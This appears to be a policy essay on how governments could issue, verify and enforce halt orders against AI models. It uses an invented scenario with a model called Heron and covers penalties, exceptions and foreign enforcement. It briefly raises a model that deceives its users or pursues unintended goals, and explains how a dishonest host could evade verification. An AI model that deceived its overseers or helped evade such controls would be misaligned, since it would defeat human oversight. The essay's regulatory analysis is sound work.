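Even the most urgent airworthiness directive, which applies "prior to further flight", normally lets an aircraft already in the air finish its flight. An AI system has no natural equivalent of landing. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming patients, a halt order that takes effect at 5 p.m. could leave staff with only half the patients sorted.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of harm to a hospital or utility from the June suspension. This is weak evidence that halts are safe, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few essential services could have come to rely on it. Halting a model that hospitals had used for two years could be much more harmful. Barnett expects growing dependence on AI to make governments more reluctant to restrain it, so a lack of backups could also discourage officials from issuing a necessary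 order.

The law firm Steptoe concluded from the events of June that companies should not let anything critical depend on a single model. That is sensible, but a second product may not help if it uses the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared an underlying model and went offline together. Suppliers should therefore have to tell essential services which model their products use.

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is unavailable. Hospitals would need to be able to sort patients by urgency, banks to authorise payments and utilities to keep the water running, though they could work more slowly than before. US rules for health data, banks and the power grid already cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI.

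Such a duty would require a hospital to keep staff trained in a manual procedure they rarely used, or to pay for a second system, and the expense might lead a small clinic not to use AI at all. The requirement should depend on what would happen if the model stopped, so that a tool that drafts letters does not need the same backup as one that controls a water pump.

Equipment may also need to stop in a particular sequence. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the leak that the shutdown was meant to prevent, and abruptly halting an AI system that runs physical equipment could create a similar problem. Perez would require such equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone nearby could use to begin a safe stop. The law could require a delay before actions such as bank transfers become final, so that someone has time to cancel them.

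Officials could also let hospitals keep using the model for a few days after everyone else has stopped. Whether this is safe depends on the danger. If criminals can use the model to write malicious software, letting a hospital continue to sort patients with it may add little risk, provided that outsiders cannot get access. If the model itself deceives its users or pursues goals they did not intend, a hospital may be one of the worst places to leave it running. Officials should state in the order which danger they have found, because otherwise a hospital cannot judge whether it is safer to keep using the model for another day or switch to its backup at once.

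## How could a halt order be enforced across all three?

To enforce a halt order, officials would have to find everyone who runs the model, confirm that each has stopped and penalise those who have not. No US law yet gives them all the powers they would need, so the example below is invented, including the model and the companies. It assumes a law that bans everyone from running a halted model or providing access to it, except as the order allows, and requires hosts to cut off customers whom officials name.

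### An invented order, hour by hour

A developer, Larkfield, has trained a model called Heron. Larkfield serves Heron directly and also sells it through two cloud hosts, Northcloud and Southcloud, which run it in their own data centres. Wardline, a software company, uses Northcloud's copy in a product that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to see first. Somebody has also stolen Heron's weights, and a company abroad is running them on its own machines.

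Government testers find a simple trick that makes Heron write working attacks on the computers that control water supplies, and an agency with the power to order a halt then acts.

- Tuesday, 9:00 a.m. The agency publishes the order and sends it to Larkfield and both hosts. The order describes the danger, identifies the weights and sets a deadline of 11:00. Hospitals may keep using Heron for another 24 hours.
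- 9:15. The companies confirm with the agency that the order is genuine. They then stop the automatic deletion of logs and save a copy of the weights.
- 10:00. Each company sends the agency a list of the places where it runs Heron and the customers it serves. The agency finds Wardline on Northcloud's list and asks it which hospitals use the product.
- 10:50. Larkfield shuts down its service. Northcloud withdraws Heron from every customer except Wardline. Southcloud withdraws it in 11 of its 12 regions, but an old fallback setting keeps it running in the twelfth.
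- 11:00. The agency's staff send test requests through ordinary customer accounts. Every service they try refuses, but they do not try Southcloud's twelfth region.
- 5:30 p.m. Southcloud's engineers find the mistake. They shut down the last region at 5:40 and tell the agency at 6:00.
- Wednesday, 9:00 a.m. The last hospital switches to having nurses sort patients without the software.
- 11:00. Northcloud closes Wardline's access. The stolen copy is still running abroad.

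A two-hour deadline is short but not unrealistic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The companies secure their logs first because investigators need them and, as Perez points out, a sudden loss of power can corrupt them.

| Party | What it must do | What record shows it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Stop its service and stop distributing the weights | Time of the last answered request, log of refusals, signed confirmation | The agency, by test requests and a later audit |
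| Northcloud | Withdraw Heron, keeping only Wardline's access until Wednesday | Log showing Wardline as the only remaining user | The agency, which can compare Wardline's log |
| Southcloud | Withdraw Heron in all 12 regions | Log for each region, including the late one | The agency, after Southcloud's own report |
| Wardline | Warn the hospitals and disconnect Heron by Wednesday | Record of the software change, hospitals' replies | The agency, which can compare Northcloud's log |
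| Hospitals | Switch to another way of sorting patients | Signed note of when they switched | The health regulator |
| Company abroad | Stop, if its own country's law requires it | Probably none | Authorities there, if they cooperate |

Security specialists already recommend a similar division of work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that after an incident the organisations using a model should disable the affected applications, while the company providing it cuts off access and isolates the machines that answer requests.

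The agency can compare Northcloud's log with Wardline's because both companies recorded the same requests. If Northcloud recorded closing the account at 11:00 and Wardline recorded receiving answers at noon, one of the logs is wrong. The agency has no second record of Larkfield's internal use of Heron, so it would need to inspect Larkfield's systems or hear from its employees.

### The compliance record

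An aircraft owner keeps a line in the status record for each directive. For a halted model, the equivalent would be an entry for each service that runs it. Southcloud's entry, also invented, might look like this on Tuesday evening:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | 2026-H-01, original issue |
| Model | Heron, with the digital fingerprint of its weights |
| Service | Southcloud model catalogue, 12 regions |
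| Method of compliance | Withdrawn from catalogue, machines reassigned |
| Deadline | Tuesday, 11:00 a.m. |
| Last request answered | 10:50 a.m. in 11 regions, 5:40 p.m. in one |
| Requests answered after the deadline | 1.6 million |
| Requests refused by 6:00 p.m. | 2.3 million |
| Exceptions in use | None |
| Signed by | Head of operations, 6:00 p.m. |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from the file of weights. It identifies an exact copy better than a name does, since a host can rename a model. But unlike an aircraft part's serial number, which stays the same after a repair, the hash changes with even slight further training, so officials cannot use it to recognise a modified copy.

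The list of services has to exist before the order does. Southcloud missed a region because nobody had recorded the fallback setting.

Signed confirmations matter because officials cannot visit every customer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require confirmation only from the company that receives an order, not from its customers. Perez finds that the EU AI Act, which is already law, makes companies notify one another about a dangerous system but never makes anyone confirm that the system has stopped running. A US company that gave a federal agency a false signed confirmation could already be committing a crime under section 1001 of title 18, which also covers false aircraft records.

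California's AI Transparency Act is a small precedent for binding two companies at once. The act, in operation since August 2, 2026, covers image and video generators that label their output as AI-made. If a company learns that a licensee has altered its system so that the system can no longer label its output, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee has a separate duty to stop using the system. Neither company can excuse itself by blaming the other, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

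### What officials can verify

Large AI companies already keep most of the necessary logs. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as it stood in May 2026. All four measure how much text goes in and out with each request and can trace the request to a customer's account. They can also suspend a customer.

These logs may not last long enough for an audit. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and it has agreed not to retain some customers' content at all. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models, including Fable 5. An audit four months after a halt could therefore find nothing unless the order had stopped the logs from being deleted. Location records show which region accepted a request, but not which chips processed it.

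A more basic problem is that the company under investigation supplies the logs. The agency can send test requests, but a dishonest host could refuse the inspectors' requests while still serving other customers, or sell Heron under another name.

In a similar fraud, a company charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests using only a model's text had serious difficulty detecting this. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words worked better but was still not accurate enough, and many companies do not reveal those probabilities.

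*DiFR* (2025) describes a more promising method for a checker who has a trusted copy of the model. The checker sends a request with randomness switched off, runs the same request on the trusted copy and compares the answers, which should be nearly identical if the models are the same. The method distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly using 300 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces). Anyone can already use it on open-weight models.

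The agency could also compare a suspicious service with the copy of Heron that Larkfield saved on Tuesday morning. A close match would be strong evidence that Heron was still on sale, but a version that somebody had trained further would probably not match.

Southcloud might also want to prove that it now runs a permitted model in Heron's place. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing system in which a company publishes the hash of the model it claims to use and records the numerical scores behind each word the model chooses. Auditors then check a random sample. The system covers only services that take part, so it cannot reveal a second, hidden service.

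Hardware could provide better evidence, because some chips have a protected area that can certify which program they are running. Ansari expects this to become usable for AI services in two to three years, since none of the four companies yet offers it through its ordinary model service. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer is perhaps five to ten years away, because producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

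Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for governments to check each other's large AI projects:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff; and
- the work of intelligence agencies.

They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but expect that determined governments could get around the chips and devices until researchers make much more progress. They also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If Southcloud refused to hand over its logs, the agency would then not have to prove what they contained.

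All six are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but the thief's customer abroad may need only a few chips. Officials can therefore verify with reasonable confidence that a known service has stopped answering requests, but not that nobody is running the model. Barnett and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips soon, because tracking them will become harder with time.

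### Counting violations

Counting a violation for each request that a halted model answers, as aviation does for each flight, would produce absurd totals. Anthropic's top published usage tier allowed a customer 4,000 requests a minute, according to Ansari. At that rate, one customer's requests would outnumber the 61,242 flights in the Southwest case in about 15 minutes.

Suppose one such customer used Southcloud's forgotten region for the 400 minutes between 11:00 and 5:40, making 1.6 million requests. The table compares the maximum penalties, assuming Southcloud has an annual turnover of $50 billion.

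| Unit of violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each request, at the FAA's current limit | 1.6 million × $75,000 | $120 billion |
| Each request, at the $122 a flight that Southwest settled for | 1.6 million × $122 | $195 million |
| Each day, at the AI Kill Switch Act's limit for defying an order | 1 × $20 million | $20 million |
| Each deployment, at the same amount | 1 × $20 million | $20 million, however long it ran |
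| Share of turnover, at the EU AI Act's limit | 3% × $50 billion | $1.5 billion, however long it ran |

An agency could ask for much less than the maximum, as the FAA does. But if the maximum for a seven-hour mistake is $120 billion, a company can hardly predict what it will have to pay. Requests also differ too much to be a fair unit. An agent might send hundreds to complete a task that another program completes with a single long request.

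A fixed penalty for each deployment is simpler, but it would give a company that has already missed the deadline no further reason to hurry. The total would also depend on what counts as a deployment. Southcloud's catalogue could count as one deployment, as 12 if each region is counted separately, or as thousands if each customer account is.

A daily penalty keeps growing until the company stops, and it is easy to calculate from the logs. It should probably be charged for each day a company runs or sells the halted model, separately for each service the company controls. Southcloud's catalogue would count as one service and an unrelated product that used Heron as another.

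#### Is $20 million a day enough?

Anthropic's plan to sell shares has made its finances public. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter ending June 30, or about $127 million a day. Quarterly figures in a share prospectus are normally unaudited, so this one probably is too.

A fine of $20 million a day would be about 16 percent of that revenue. If the halted model brought in more than 16 percent, the company would receive more each day than it paid in fines. But Anthropic's operating income for the quarter was $1 billion, or about $11 million a day, so the fine would have turned its operating profit into a loss.

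A rich company could still afford $20 million a day for a long time. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay that amount for 18 years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge caused by the company's rising valuation, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

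The law should therefore not rely on fines alone. Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House, Homeland Security could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal court. A company that disobeyed a judge's order would risk being held in contempt.

A penalty based on turnover adjusts to the size of the company, but it can lag behind rapid growth. The EU AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. A 3 percent fine on Anthropic in 2026 would therefore be based on its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion and come to about $138 million, roughly one day's revenue in spring 2026. The same fine in 2027 would be at least $489 million, because Anthropic's 2026 revenue had already reached $16.3 billion by the middle of the year.

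Setting the daily maximum as a share of the company's most recent quarterly revenue could reduce these problems. A developer as large as Anthropic would then face a bigger daily fine than a regional software company, and the fine would keep growing until the company obeyed. Hospitals and small businesses would need much lower limits, as they have in aviation.

### Exceptions

The hospitals in the example could use Heron for an extra day because criminals could not reach it through Wardline's account. An exception like this should list the accounts it covers and end at a fixed time, so that a host can apply it without judging which customers are important.

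An exception for repairs and research should be narrow too. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt any organisation that runs or provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This seems too broad for a halt order. If Heron can attack water supplies, a university's copy is as dangerous as a company's and may be easier to steal. Researchers who test the model on isolated machines should have to tell the agency who will have access and when the work will end.

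People who defend computer systems may also want an exception that lets them keep using a halted model. Heron, for example, could help a water company find the flaws that an attacker would use. The government made a similar exception for Mythos 5 in June. Such exceptions could easily become a privilege for companies with good government contacts, so the agency should publish the conditions for getting one. It may sometimes have to keep the names of exempt users secret, particularly military ones, but it could still tell Congress how many there are.

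### Companies that report their own lapses

Southcloud found its own mistake and reported it within half an hour. As in aviation, a heavy fine could discourage others from doing the same. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* similarly says that people speak more honestly in reviews after an emergency if the reviewers are not trying to assign blame.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when setting a fine, to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily and had tried in good faith to comply. A trivial ("de minimis") violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, and neither would a violation caused by a technical defect.

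Thirty days may be a reasonable time to fix a late report or an error in a record, but it is much too long to leave a halted model running. Southcloud's old fallback setting could qualify as a technical defect. Read literally, the bill would let Southcloud discover that Heron was still running, leave it running for four weeks and then claim that it had never broken the law.

A better rule would forgive a lapse only if the company cut off access as soon as it discovered the problem, reported it within a day and corrected the cause. It would not forgive requests answered after the discovery, just as Southwest did not deserve forgiveness for flights it made after it knew about the missed inspections. Southcloud would probably escape a fine, because it shut down the region in ten minutes. If it made the same mistake during the next halt, the agency should be less lenient.

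Some companies will not report themselves, so employees who report them need protection too. According to Perez, California and Connecticut prohibit developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. These laws would not cover an engineer at a cloud host that does not develop such models, although that engineer might be the only person who knew Heron was still running.

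### Appeals

An appeal should not normally suspend a halt order, because the danger would continue while the two sides argued. The AI Kill Switch Act follows this principle. If a company asked Homeland Security to reconsider an order, the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as denied, and the company could then go to court.

This would prevent the department from delaying a company's appeal by staying silent, but it would also let the department reject a request without giving reasons, which would leave the court little to review. Requiring a short written answer would take officials little time, since they should already know why they issued the order.

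The bill also gives these rights only to the company that receives the order. A hospital that lost Heron could not use them, even if the order endangered its patients. It would have to persuade Northcloud or Larkfield to appeal, or bring its own lawsuit, as Legion did in June. Hospitals and other essential services should at least be able to ask the agency for more time and get an answer within hours.

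Perez also points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Larkfield might retrain Heron and have no way to find out whether it had done enough for the order to be lifted. The law should require each order to state which tests the corrected model must pass and who will run them.

### Companies abroad

The agency has no direct power over the stolen copy of Heron. Italy's action against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, shows how hard it can be to enforce an order against a foreign company that does not accept it.

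On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave the two companies behind DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied early, claiming that they did not operate in Italy and that European data protection law did not apply to them (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). The Garante found the reply inadequate. On January 30 it ordered both companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

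The order bound Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, not Italian internet providers or users. It concerned personal data rather than the model itself, so an Italian company could presumably still download DeepSeek's published weights and run them on its own computers.

Access only partly ended. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by January 30, but the companies said they had removed it themselves, apparently before the order. The website still worked that day, and Longo later reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians could still use it and any copy of the app they had already installed.

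The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but did not ask them to block DeepSeek, because Italian law gave it no power to do so. Italy does have that power over pirated football broadcasts and illegal betting. The association, which did not include the largest providers, said it was willing to talk but blocked nothing. The Garante told Longo's newspaper that if it could not block an unlawful service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

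Anthropic obeyed its order within hours, while DeepSeek's owners disputed that Italian authorities had any power over them. This difference seems to come from where the companies were based rather than how the orders were worded. Anthropic had its offices, staff and money in the country that issued its order, while DeepSeek's owners had no office in Europe. An order that names only the developer may therefore work well within the developer's own country but fail elsewhere. Italy would have needed a law that also bound the companies connecting its residents to the service.

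A US agency could ask for the same power, but it would not help much with Heron. The Garante wanted to protect Italians from a service they were using, so blocking their access would have achieved its aim. In the invented case, the danger is that somebody abroad will use Heron to attack American water supplies, which they could do even if nobody in the United States had access to it. The agency could ask the foreign government to seize the machines. Until that happened, its most useful step would be to warn the water companies and help them fix the flaws that Heron can exploit.
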